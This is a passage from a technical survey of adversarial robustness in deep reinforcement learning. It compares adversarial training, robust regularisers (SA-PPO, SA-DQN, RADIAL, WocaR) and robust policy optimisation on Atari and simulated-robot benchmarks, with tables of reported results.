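A third option is to store true states and put the adversary into the target. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, by Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, uses a target of the form

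r + γ · average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ chosen at the falsified version of s′,

where the average covers the adversary's possible choices. In the Pong example this gives r − γ, because the falsified frame determines the action and the true state determines what that action is worth. The target approximates the worst-case Bellman equation of the SA-MDP, which the naive target does not. The policy must also learn to act on falsified observations, so the actor trains on them while the critic scores its actions in the true state.

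### Recovery in Breakout and Pong

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) reported the first detailed measurements of how p affects training. It followed up on the pair's earlier attack on a learning DQN. The adversary sat between the game and the agent, with access to the network's weights at every step, and could alter any pixel but not the score. It used FGSM with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, and began attacking once the agents had roughly converged.

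Behzadan and Munir tried p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 on Breakout and Pong. With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' scores fell steadily and then recovered. With p at 0.8 or 1.0, they did not recover during the experiment. When the attacks stopped, the agents that had recovered played almost as well as the original agent, while those trained at the two higher values still played badly.

The pattern held both for agents that explored by occasionally taking random actions and for agents that used NoisyNet, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. The NoisyNet agents fell to lower scores but began to recover sooner. When the adversary attacked every frame in testing, the agents that explored with random actions scored higher.

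Adversarially trained agents also withstood these test attacks better than agents trained without an adversary, but the improvement was limited. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to about −5, so the agent still lost most points. The test attack was also the same single-step FGSM that the agents had trained on, with the same budget.

Behzadan and Munir suggested that the dip occurs because the agent needs a critical mass of perturbed transitions in its replay buffer before random samples represent the attack well enough to learn from. This fits the delay between the start of the attack and the recovery. But perturbed transitions accumulate twice as fast at p = 0.8 as at p = 0.4. If their number were all that mattered, the agents at 0.8 should have recovered sooner, so something else must have stopped them.

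### The argument for a threshold at one half

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, looked for the cause in the contents of the replay buffer. An observation o in the buffer may be genuine, or it may be a perturbed observation of some other state u. The record contains what follows from o in the first case and what follows from u in the second. Both kinds of record are stored under o, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart.

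Their argument concerns the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the learning target and the current estimate. If q is the share of o's records that are disguises, the expected error is

q · [ r(u) + γ · V(u′) ] + (1 − q) · [ r(o) + γ · V(o′) ] − V(o),

where u′ and o′ are the states that follow u and o. The disguises therefore shift the target by q times the difference between the two brackets. Behzadan and Hsu reasoned that this bias shrinks during training only if the probability of drawing genuine records keeps rising. They reduced this condition to a requirement that the share of genuine records exceed p, which they interpreted as p < 0.5.

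The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The adversary always succeeds in changing the agent's action.
- It settles for any wrong action and does not aim for the worst one.
- It attacks every state with the same probability.
- The algorithm draws from the buffer uniformly. The settings listed for their own agents use prioritised replay, which draws surprising transitions more often.
- The same observation occurs both as a genuine state and as a disguise. With Atari frames and a budget of one grey level this almost never happens exactly, so the two kinds of record can interfere only because the network treats similar frames alike.

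Even with these assumptions, the last step does not follow. If p is constant, the share of genuine records falls from 100% to 1 − p and stays there. It does not rise at either p = 0.2 or p = 0.8, yet agents recovered at p = 0.2.

The bias grows smoothly with p, with no special threshold at 0.5, because DQN's squared loss pulls an estimate towards the average of its targets. Suppose action A earns 10 when o is genuine and 0 when the attack produced it. The estimate for A then settles at 10 × (1 − p). If action B earns 5 in both cases, the agent switches to B once p exceeds 0.5. If B earns 3, the agent switches at 0.7, and if B earns 8, at 0.2. Switching is the right response to the attack in this example, since B then earns more on average. The agent loses reward only when the attack stops and it keeps choosing B.

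### How the buffer fills

Behzadan and Hsu tested the same four values of p on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the longest episode earns a reward of 500. The attacks again began after the agent had converged. The agent recovered quickly at p = 0.2 and 0.4 but failed to recover at 0.8 and 1.0. Neither this study nor the Atari one tried a value between 0.4 and 0.8, so a threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

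The buffer held 50,000 clean transitions when the attack began. Each new transition replaced the oldest, and a fraction p of the new ones were perturbed. After n steps, the buffer therefore contained about p × n perturbed transitions, until n reached 50,000 and their share leveled off at p.

| Attack probability p | After 12,500 steps | After 25,000 | After 31,250 | After 50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
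| 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |

At p = 0.8, perturbed transitions fill more than half the buffer after 31,250 steps, because 0.8 × 31,250 = 25,000. At p = 0.4, they level off at 20,000 and never reach half.

The CartPole curves show the effect of this slow turnover. At p = 0.8 and 1.0, the agent's score peaked early in the attack, and the peak disappeared at around 50,000 steps. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peak to clean transitions from before the attack, the last of which leave the buffer at that point. A short experiment could therefore miss the collapse. At p = 0.8, perturbed transitions would take 625,000 steps to fill more than half of a million-transition buffer, the size that Zhang and colleagues used for DDPG.

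The old transitions also showed the agent balancing the pole successfully. At p = 0.8, a fifth of the new transitions are unperturbed, but they come from an agent that keeps dropping the pole. Once the old transitions are gone, the buffer may contain too few examples of good balancing to learn from, whatever the proportion of perturbed observations. This would explain why recovery fails at high p, though neither study tested it. PPO has no replay buffer to retain older transitions, so the perturbed share is about p from the first attacked batch onwards.

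### Guided exploration

Behzadan and Hsu also objected that attacking all states with equal probability wastes experience, because a mistake costs far more in some states than in others. Their remedy, adversarially guided exploration, changes how the agent picks its exploratory actions. It gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( [ max over a′ of Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] / T ),

where T is an exploration rate that declines during training. The worse an action looks, the more often the agent tries it. With Q-values of 10, 9 and 5 and T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. The agent thus practises the mistakes that an adversary would want it to make, and learns what follows from them.

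On CartPole, guided exploration made training steadier than ordinary random exploration and needed far fewer steps than the adversarial training described above. Behzadan and Hsu then trained a second DQN agent as an adversary. The adversary did less damage to the guided agent than to one trained with ordinary exploration, even though it used more perturbations against the guided agent.

CartPole is a weak test of this method because it has only two actions, left and right. Ordinary random exploration already picks the worse one half the time, so guidance can at most double that rate. The robustness test also compared the method only with an agent trained without attacks, not with an adversarially trained one. The exploration rule changes only what the agent does, so it may teach the agent to recover from a wrong action, but it does not directly make the network less sensitive to a falsified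 observation.

### Failures on harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues used naive adversarial training as a baseline for their own methods, and tested it on more tasks and with stronger attacks. The table shows their results for simulated robots, with 0%, 50% or 100% of the training steps attacked. The last three columns give the lowest score across five test attacks.

| Task | Algorithm | Natural, 0% | Natural, 50% | Natural, 100% | Attacked, 0% | Attacked, 50% | Attacked, 100% |
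|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 174 | 6 | 734 | 42 | 4 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | −11 | −113 | 914 | −12 | −115 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 234 | 141 | 884 | 98 | 113 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 | 1,522 | 1,082 | 142 | 31 | −52 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 | 2,694 | 973 | 606 | 41 | 24 |
| Inverted Pendulum | DDPG | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 39 | 82 |
| Reacher | DDPG | −4.4 | −5.2 | −5.7 | −27.9 | −25.8 | −27.4 |
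| Walker2d | DDPG | 1,870 | 1,818 | 462 | 790 | 837 | 302 |

The PPO agents learned almost nothing. Attacks lowered the Walker2d agent's score only slightly, from −11 to −12, because it was already very low. A small gap between natural and robust return is therefore a sign of success only if both are high.

The agents in these PPO experiments trained against the misdirected attack that minimises V(ŝ). That attack lowered a finished Walker2d agent's score by only about 30 points, yet agents trained under it never learned to walk. So an attack that does little harm to a finished agent can still prevent one from learning. The collapse alone doesn't show that training with a well-aimed adversary fails, and Li and colleagues found milder losses with a better one in 2026.

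The DDPG results are better evidence against the naive method. DDPG learns a Q-function, so its adversary did not have to minimise V, and each figure comes from the median agent of eleven training runs. Attacking half the steps left the natural return almost unchanged on four tasks and lowered it by about a fifth on Hopper. But the agents gained almost no robustness. Their robust return rose only on Reacher and Walker2d, by much less than the variation between episodes, and fell sharply on Ant, Hopper and Inverted Pendulum.

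Unfamiliar test attacks cannot fully explain these results, because the DDPG agents trained with half of their steps attacked also did worse than ordinary agents on two tasks under the critic-based attack, the type used in their training. They scored 1,789 on Hopper, compared with 2,504 for ordinary agents, and 703 on Inverted Pendulum, where ordinary agents scored a perfect 1,000. On the other three tasks they did better, but again only slightly.

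For Atari, Zhang and colleagues followed Behzadan and Munir's approach and attacked half of the frames during training. The natural score fell from 21 to 10 on Pong, from 34 to 25 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 1,126 on BankHeist. Behzadan and Munir had measured partial protection against FGSM on Pong, but under ten-step PGD, a stronger attack, Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained agents lost every point in Pong and scored 0 in Freeway. In BankHeist they scored 9, compared with 56 for agents without adversarial training, and in RoadRunner the attack cut their score from 22,944 to 14.

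### When more attacked experience helps

Later experiments show that a high share of attacked experience does not always ruin training. Nakanishi and colleagues varied this share for agents based on soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that uses a replay buffer, as DDPG does, and also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. In every case, the buffer stored true states, and the learning target and policy update both included the adversary. Only the share of actions the agent chose under attack while collecting data differed.

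| Task | Share of attacked experience | Natural return | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary SAC | 10,985 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Ant | Ordinary SAC | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| Ant | 0% | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | 50% | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant | 100% | 6,069 | 2,908 |

On HalfCheetah, each increase in the share of attacked experience made the agent more robust and lowered its natural return. On Ant, where training also included a robust regulariser, the agent needed some attacked experience to have any real robustness, but the difference between 50% and 100% was well within the variation between episodes. Training did not collapse on either task when the share exceeded one half, so any threshold must depend on what the algorithm stores and how it computes its targets,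 as well as on p.

Nakanishi and colleagues attribute the poor robustness at 0% to the states the agent visits. If the agent collects all its data without an adversary, the buffer contains mostly favourable states, such as a robot in mid-stride. The learning target accounts for an attack on the next step from such a state, but the agent never learns what happens after a long series of attacks has pushed it off balance.

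Constant attack still carried risks. On Ant, three of eight training runs at 100% got stuck in a poor solution, but two of eight was typical, so the difference is too small to show much. When Nakanishi and colleagues trained SAC against a separately learned adversary, its constant presence made the agent too pessimistic and slowed learning, especially on Ant. Leaving the adversary out of data collection made the agent too optimistic, so they used an even mix of the two approaches.

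Some current methods avoid the problem by collecting clean experience and perturbing it afterwards. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes a version of PPO for teams of agents that must reach their goals without colliding. This version replaces the observations in a fixed fraction of each training minibatch with perturbed ones. Because the replacement happens during the update, the adversary does not drive the agents into bad states while they gather data, but the agents also gain no experience of recovering from a successful attack. The method also adds two terms to the loss that penalise the policy for changing its output when an observation changes slightly.

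## Penalising sensitivity in the loss

The main alternative to attacking an agent while it acts is to use worst-case observations only in the loss. The agent acts on true observations and stores what happens. At each update, the algorithm takes states from this experience, looks for the observation within the budget that changes the network's output most, and penalises that change. Because the agent never acts on the altered observations, they don't corrupt the data it collects.

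Zhang and colleagues developed the best-known versions of this idea alongside the SA-MDP. They added such a penalty, a robust regulariser, to three algorithms, producing SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

### What a change in behaviour can cost

The penalty comes from a bound on the return that an adversary can take away. The bound uses the total variation distance (TV) between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. For any policy π,

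max over s of [ V(s) − W(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ),

with α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R.

Here V is the value without an adversary, W is the worst-case value, ŝ is any observation in B(s), and R is the size of the largest reward. The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy in the same environment and applies an earlier bound on the difference between two policies' values. In the brackets, the 1 accounts for reward lost through the wrong action itself, and the other term accounts for the effect of reaching different states afterwards.

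With γ = 0.99, the second term is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 times the largest reward. TV is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of difference, using the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2). For two normal distributions with the same spread, KL is the squared shift in the mean divided by twice the variance. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 and an attack shifts the mean by 0.1, KL is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125, so TV is at most 0.25.

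The bound then allows a loss of about 4,950 times the largest reward, R. But with this discount factor every return lies between −100R and +100R, so no agent can lose more than 200R. The bound only becomes informative when TV is below about 0.01, which in this example means a shift in the mean of less than about 0.005. Training does not bring TV that low. For a Hopper agent trained with SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues certified a KL of at most 0.123, nearly the same as in the example, compared with 32 for an ordinary agent.

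The bound can be nearly tight, so its large constant is not just the result of a careless proof. An agent might earn 1 at every step until it falls, and −1 at every step from then on. Without an adversary it never falls, so its return is 100. If an attack gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step, TV is 0.001 and the return drops to about 82, a loss of 18.2 compared with the 19.8 the bound allows. Where one mistake is irreversible, tiny changes in behaviour can reduce the return this much. The bound is therefore a good reason to penalise such changes, but it guarantees nothing about the return of the resulting agents.

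### Penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

The MAD attack maximises the squared change in the mean action, scaled by the variance. For PPO with normally distributed actions and the same covariance matrix in every state, the KL divergence is half of this quantity. SA-PPO finds the ŝ that maximises the divergence for each state in the batch, then adds the sum of these maxima, weighted by κ, to PPO's loss. It therefore trains directly against the MAD attack. The bound refers to the worst state anywhere, but the algorithm can only sum over states that the agent has visited.

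DDPG's policy is deterministic, so any change in the action, however small, raises TV from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this jump by computing TV as if normal noise with standard deviation σ were added to the action. For small changes, TV is then about 0.4 · d/σ, where d is the distance between the actions at s and ŝ. (Their formula has 0.8 because it omits the usual factor of ½, but κ absorbs any constant.) The penalty for SA-DDPG is therefore proportional to the largest d in the box.

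DQN has the same problem, since its preferred action either changes or does not. SA-DQN works on the Q-values instead. If a* is the preferred action at the true state, the penalty is

max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where c is a small positive margin. Take c = 1, and suppose that at the worst observation a* is worth 10 and the best alternative 9.6. The penalty is −0.4, and training pushes the two values apart until the gap reaches 1, where the penalty stops changing.

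This is almost the same as image classification with a* as the label, except that nobody has checked that a* is correct. If a* is a mistake, the penalty trains the agent to keep making that mistake under attack, which is one reason SA-DQN starts with a period of clean training.

An agent can also minimise any of these penalties by ignoring its observations. Only the ordinary loss term discourages this, so the result depends on κ. Zhang and colleagues searched over six values between 0.003 and 1 for SA-PPO. For SA-DDPG, they searched between 0.1 and 3 on the two simplest tasks and between 30 and 1,000 on the others.

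### Searching the box or bounding it

Each penalty contains a maximum over all observations in the box, which the algorithm has to approximate. One way is a gradient search. For PPO and DDPG, Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy search from the MAD attack:

ŝ(k+1) = clip to the box [ ŝ(k) + η · gradient of the penalty at ŝ(k) + √(2η/β) · ξ ].

Here η is the step size, ξ is fresh normal noise and a larger β means less noise. SA-PPO takes ten steps and SA-DDPG takes five. For DQN, ordinary PGD is enough. A search can only underestimate the maximum, so training may remove the changes it finds and leave larger ones elsewhere in the box.

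Convex relaxation errs in the other direction, by computing limits that may be too wide but that the network's output cannot exceed for any observation in the box. The simplest method of this kind, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. In a made-up network, the input x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and two hidden units output 1 + x and 1 + 0.8x. Their intervals are 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.92 to 1.08. If the network outputs the first unit minus the second, the method gives limits of −0.18 and 0.18. The actual output is 0.2x, which never exceeds 0.02 in size. The limits are nine times too wide because the method lets each unit take its extreme value separately, although both depend on the same x.

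Tighter relaxations account for how each unit depends on the input. Zhang and colleagues combined one with interval bounds, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally. The true maximum cannot exceed an upper bound, so training that lowers the bound also limits the maximum. However, the agent may also be penalised for changes that no observation could cause.

### The original results

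The table compares ordinary agents with agents trained by each method. The attacked scores for the robots are the lowest over five attacks, and those for the Atari games come from ten-step PGD.

| Task | Algorithm | Ordinary, natural | Ordinary, attacked | Search, natural | Search, attacked | Relaxation, natural | Relaxation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
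| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Inverted Pendulum | DDPG | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | DDPG | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.4 | −12.1 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Walker2d | DDPG | 1,870 | 790 | 3,318 | 1,210 | 4,540 | 1,986 |
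| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 0 | 34 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

Robust return rose on every task, usually with little or no drop in natural return. On Humanoid, natural return rose as well. The largest contrast was on RoadRunner, where naive adversarial training scored 14 under attack, while SA-DQN scored 20,402 with the gradient search and 44,732 with relaxation.

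Relaxation did at least as well as the search on all four Atari games, but the search did better on six of the eight robot tasks. This may be because a few gradient steps cover the few dozen dimensions of a robot's observations fairly well, but the thousands of pixels in an Atari frame much less well. Relaxation is also slower. Training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN agent, 40 with PGD search and 50 with relaxation.

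In return, relaxation can certify actions, that is, prove that no observation in the box would change them. It certified every action in the Pong and Freeway test games, 98% in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. If every action in a game is certified, so is the score from that starting position. Otherwise, certifying the score requires playing out every combination of possible actions, and twenty uncertified steps with two options each already make about a million games. The PGD-trained Pong agent had no certified actions but still won every point under attack, so an agent without certified actions isn't necessarily vulnerable.

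Because single training runs are unreliable, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with PPO and 15 with SA-PPO on each task and attacked them all. The median and both quartiles of the robust return were higher with the penalty, and the improvement in Humanoid's natural return also held across runs. The DDPG rows in the table show the median agent of eleven runs. Individual agents' returns still varied widely between episodes. For example, the relaxation-trained Walker2d agent with DDPG averaged 1,986 under attack, with a standard deviation of 1,993. These are the originally reported figures. Li and colleagues reran several such methods in 2026, and other researchers have questioned how much of the robustness would remain under better attacks.

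### RADIAL: penalising only the changes that matter

SA-DQN treats a switch between two equally good actions as seriously as a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a method called RADIAL that weights changes by their cost. Its loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (adversarial loss),

so κ is now the weight on clean performance. They used 0.8 for DQN and 0.5 for PPO. The adversarial loss relies on plain interval bounds, which are cheap to compute.

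For DQN, interval bounds give each action a range of Q-values over the box. RADIAL compares the range of the action taken, a, with that of every other action y:

penalty for y = D · max( 0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + 0.5 · D ),

where D is how much better a is than y at the true state, or 0 if it is no better. Suppose a is worth 10, the alternatives are worth 9.9 and 2, and each value can move by 3 in either direction. The ranges of 10 and 9.9 overlap heavily, but confusing these actions would cost only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 × (12.9 − 7 + 0.05), or about 0.6. The range of the bad action reaches only 5, below the 7 that a is sure to keep. The required margin of 4 still produces a penalty of 8 × (5 − 7 + 4) = 16.

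SA-DQN would demand a gap of 1 even between the actions worth 10 and 9.9, which forces the network to misstate their values. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values in an episode of Freeway. They trained both methods with a budget of 1/255 and then tested them with larger ones:

| Game | SA-DQN, 1/255 | SA-DQN, 3/255 | SA-DQN, 5/255 | RADIAL, 1/255 | RADIAL, 3/255 | RADIAL, 5/255 |
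|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −20 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 28 | 33 | 33 | 29 |
| BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL's advantage is clearest when attacks exceed the perturbation budget used in training. RADIAL took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. It also works better than SA-DQN with loose bounds. With plain interval bounds, SA-DQN scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack.

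RADIAL's results depend heavily on the margin, however. On RoadRunner, the natural score was 20,385 with a margin of a quarter of D, 44,495 with half and 4,870 with three quarters. The last agent also scored exactly 4,870 under every attack. Oikarinen and colleagues think it had collapsed to a simple, low-scoring policy. If so, it was robust only because its observations hardly affected its actions.

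For PPO, RADIAL changes the probability ratio ρ. The adversarial loss uses the lowest probability that any observation in the box could give an action if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse. For example, if an action had probability 0.5 under the old policy and observations in the box can move its new probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, an advantage of 2 contributes 0.4/0.5 × 2 = 1.6, and an advantage of −2 contributes 0.6/0.5 × (−2) = −2.4. The agent therefore gains by limiting how far a changed observation can lower the probability of good actions or raise that of bad ones, whereas SA-PPO penalises every change alike.

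The protection also extended to levels not used in training. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 randomly generated levels of the game Fruitbot and tested them on others. Under perturbations of 5/255, RADIAL kept its score at 25.8, while ordinary PPO's score fell from 26.1 to 8.5.

### Why clean experience helps, and what it leaves out

Training on clean experience avoids the main problems of naive adversarial training. A half-trained agent still wins some points, so it has successes to learn from. The replay buffer contains no perturbed observations, and the learning targets reflect the actual results of each action. The penalty also provides a direct gradient for making the output less sensitive, so training can correct a weakness before it loses the agent a game.

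The scores fit this account. On Hopper with DDPG, training with attacks on half the steps gave a robust return of 41, while SA-DDPG with the gradient search reached 1,609. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clean data, because SA-DDPG also trained without the penalty for the first half of its steps and then raised the budget gradually.

As with any method that collects only clean experience, the drawback is that the agent never visits the states a successful attack would lead it to. It doesn't learn to recover from them, and the penalty never reduces its network's sensitivity there either.

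A policy can also be fragile in ways that have little to do with its network. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes earn the same reward when nothing goes wrong, and the network's output may be equally stable on both, but a very small deviation beside the bomb is fatal. A penalty computed separately for each state gives the agent no reason to take the safer route.

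Their tests of DQN agents at a budget of 3/255 gave similar results. On BankHeist, the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents both scored 1,176 under PGD, which only tries to change the current action. Under an adversary trained to reduce the long-run return, their scores fell to 489 and 508, respectively.

For the same reason, a high share of certified actions does not guarantee a good score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that one changed action early in a game can put the agent on an entirely different trajectory. In their test, the agent took at each step the lowest-valued action that its bounds could not rule out. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 0 with 60% of its actions certified, while RADIAL scored 45,770 with 99% certified.

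### WocaR: estimating the worst case without attacks

Liang and colleagues tried to account for long-run damage while still collecting only clean experience. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains an extra critic to estimate the return under the worst possible attack. For a deterministic policy, this worst-case Q-function satisfies

Q_W(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_W(s′, a′) ],

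where A(s′) is the set of actions that some observation in the box around s′ would make the agent take.

Suppose the agent reaches a state where steering left, driving straight and steering right have worst-case values of 8, 5 and −50. If an adversary could make the agent steer left or drive straight, but not steer right, the target uses 5, the lower of those two values. An ordinary critic would use 8, the value of the best action, and a critic that took the minimum over all actions would use −50.

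The worst-case critic can learn from ordinary transitions, without any attack taking place, because a falsified observation affects only the agent's choice of action. Convex relaxation supplies the set A(s′), which may include actions that no observation could trigger. In that case, the estimate errs on the pessimistic side.

The policy then learns to choose actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value, so training now favours avoiding the bomb. WocaR also keeps a penalty for changes in output, but weights it in each state by the gap in value between the best and worst actions. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when the agent's choice of action makes little difference. Adding these weights to SA-PPO made it more robust too.

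Liang and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated robots and reported results for agents that ranked near the middle of 30. In the table, "learned" is the lower of an agent's scores against two adversaries trained by reinforcement learning.

| Task | SA-PPO, MAD | SA-PPO, learned | RADIAL, MAD | RADIAL, learned | WocaR, MAD | WocaR, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,624 | 2,512 | 3,994 | 2,674 | 5,850 | 4,269 |
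| Hopper | 2,652 | 856 | 3,214 | 1,439 | 3,541 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 3,668 | 1,042 | 4,494 | 1,395 | 4,177 | 2,722 |
| Ant | 4,662 | −1,296 | 4,777 | 1,544 | 5,284 | 3,164 |

SA-PPO on Ant looks safe under MAD but fails completely against a learned adversary. WocaR has the highest score in every "learned" column, and on the first three tasks it needed about half as many training steps as RADIAL. It also lost less natural return on HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO scored 7,117, WocaR 6,032, RADIAL 4,724 and SA-PPO 3,632. On BankHeist, WocaR scored 754 against the learned adversary, better than the other two but well below its natural score of 1,220.

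Part of WocaR's lead on the robot tasks may come from its network. The paper's appendix describes this network as an LSTM, which has memory, "as in vanilla PPO agents", but describes the ordinary agents' network as one without memory. If WocaR alone had memory, it could compare successive observations, which would help it against falsified ones.

WocaR's critic also has to estimate values for states that appear rarely or never in its training data, because all the data come from undisturbed episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues' SAC agents, whose learning target also included an adversary, were much less robust when they collected only undisturbed experience.

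## How the strongest adversary traps policy optimisation

A robust regulariser limits how much an agent's output can change, but training is otherwise ordinary. A more direct approach is to train the policy by gradient ascent on the SA-MDP's objective, the return under the most damaging adversary. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* calls this adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). Simulated robots trained with ARPO were hard to disrupt but walked badly. Without an adversary, their returns were 32% to 72% below those of ordinary PPO.

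Li and colleagues argue that training against the strongest adversary gets stuck at poor policies that no small change improves. They see no conflict between high return and robustness, because in the ISA-MDP, the setting they work in, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack. An agent could therefore have both if training found that policy.

### What the convergence theorem proves

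Policy-gradient methods such as PPO repeatedly adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the estimated return fastest. They stall at a first-order stationary policy where the gradient is zero and the return does not curve upwards in any direction. The best policy is normally stationary, but so are local maxima with lower returns.

For ARPO with a suitable step size, Li and colleagues prove that over K updates

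average of ‖gradient‖² ≤ 4σ · √(ΔL/K) + 2ℓ²δ/μ.

σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, and Δ is the gap in worst-case return between the starting policy and the best one. L limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and ℓ limits how fast it changes with the perturbation. The adversary's search stops within δ of the exact worst case, and μ describes how sharply the objective curves around that worst case. The first term shrinks with 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The second term shrinks only if the adversary's search becomes more exact, however long training lasts.

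A small gradient means only that training has nearly levelled off, whether or not it has found the best policy. The theorem doesn't show that ARPO misses the best policy, and ordinary policy optimisation has a similar guarantee with the same convergence rate. The location of ARPO's stationary policies must therefore explain its lower returns.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. The gradient must be bounded and change smoothly, as must the mix of states the agent visits. The sampled objective must be bowl-shaped within the perturbation box, with one lowest point that moves smoothly as the policy changes. Li and colleagues accept that these conditions may not strictly hold for deep networks, and present the proof as support for their main argument.

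The bowl assumption fails even for some very simple policies. If the agent's average action is a linear function of its observation, with normal noise added, the log-probability of any action is a dome-shaped function of the observation. It stays dome-shaped when multiplied by a positive return, so its lowest point in the box is at an edge. A slight change in the policy can then make the adversary's choice jump from one side of the box to the other.

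A further theorem links robustness to flatter optima, which may generalise better. But it assumes steps so large that plain gradient ascent near the optimum would overshoot it in every direction by at least the starting distance. Training that converges doesn't overshoot like this, so the theorem hardly applies to it.

### A trap with two states

The clearest support for the explanation is a small constructed problem. It has two states, here called Low and High, and two actions, here called climb and rest. In Low, climbing gives a reward of −0.45 and reaches High 30% of the time, while resting gives −0.10 and reaches High 1% of the time. In High, either action gives a reward of 0.50, but climbing keeps the agent there 80% of the time and resting only 1%. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show the agent either state in place of the other.

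Climbing is the best action in both states, so the problem satisfies the ISA-MDP's condition. The returns below are averages over the two starting states, which are equally likely.

| Policy | Return without an adversary | Return under the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Always climb | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Rest in Low, climb in High | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Climb in Low, rest in High | −2.09 | −2.09 |

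An ordinary agent that always rests can improve in two stages. It first learns to climb in High, which keeps it there longer. Once it climbs in High more than about 78% of the time, the reward from being in High outweighs the reward lost in reaching it, so the agent learns to climb in Low as well.

Under the strongest adversary, the change that helped the ordinary agent lowers the return. If the agent climbs only when it sees High, the adversary swaps the observations, so the agent gives up reward to leave Low and then promptly falls back.

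Raising the probability of climbing equally in both states does not help at first either. The return falls from −0.65 at zero to about −0.94 at 34%, then rises towards 1.03. Always resting is therefore a stationary point under ARPO but not in ordinary training. Its return is only 1.44 points above that of the worst policy, while the best policy's is 3.12 points above. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stationary point of this kind.

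They also found that the policies whose return no adversary can lower form two groups. Policies in the first group climb equally often in both states. Those in the second climb no more often in High than in Low, and at most 78% of the time in High. The second group is large and includes the worst policy, but its policies are immune only because they already behave as badly as the adversary could make them. When the probability of climbing in High is above 78%, only policies from the first group remain, and they form a single line leading to the optimum. Removing the point where that line begins would split the robust set in two.

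The dip in return between always resting and always climbing traps the agent. Li and colleagues give the narrow connection as a reason why training gets stuck, but an agent doesn't have to stay inside the robust set while it learns. Once both probabilities exceed 78%, training can raise whichever is lower.

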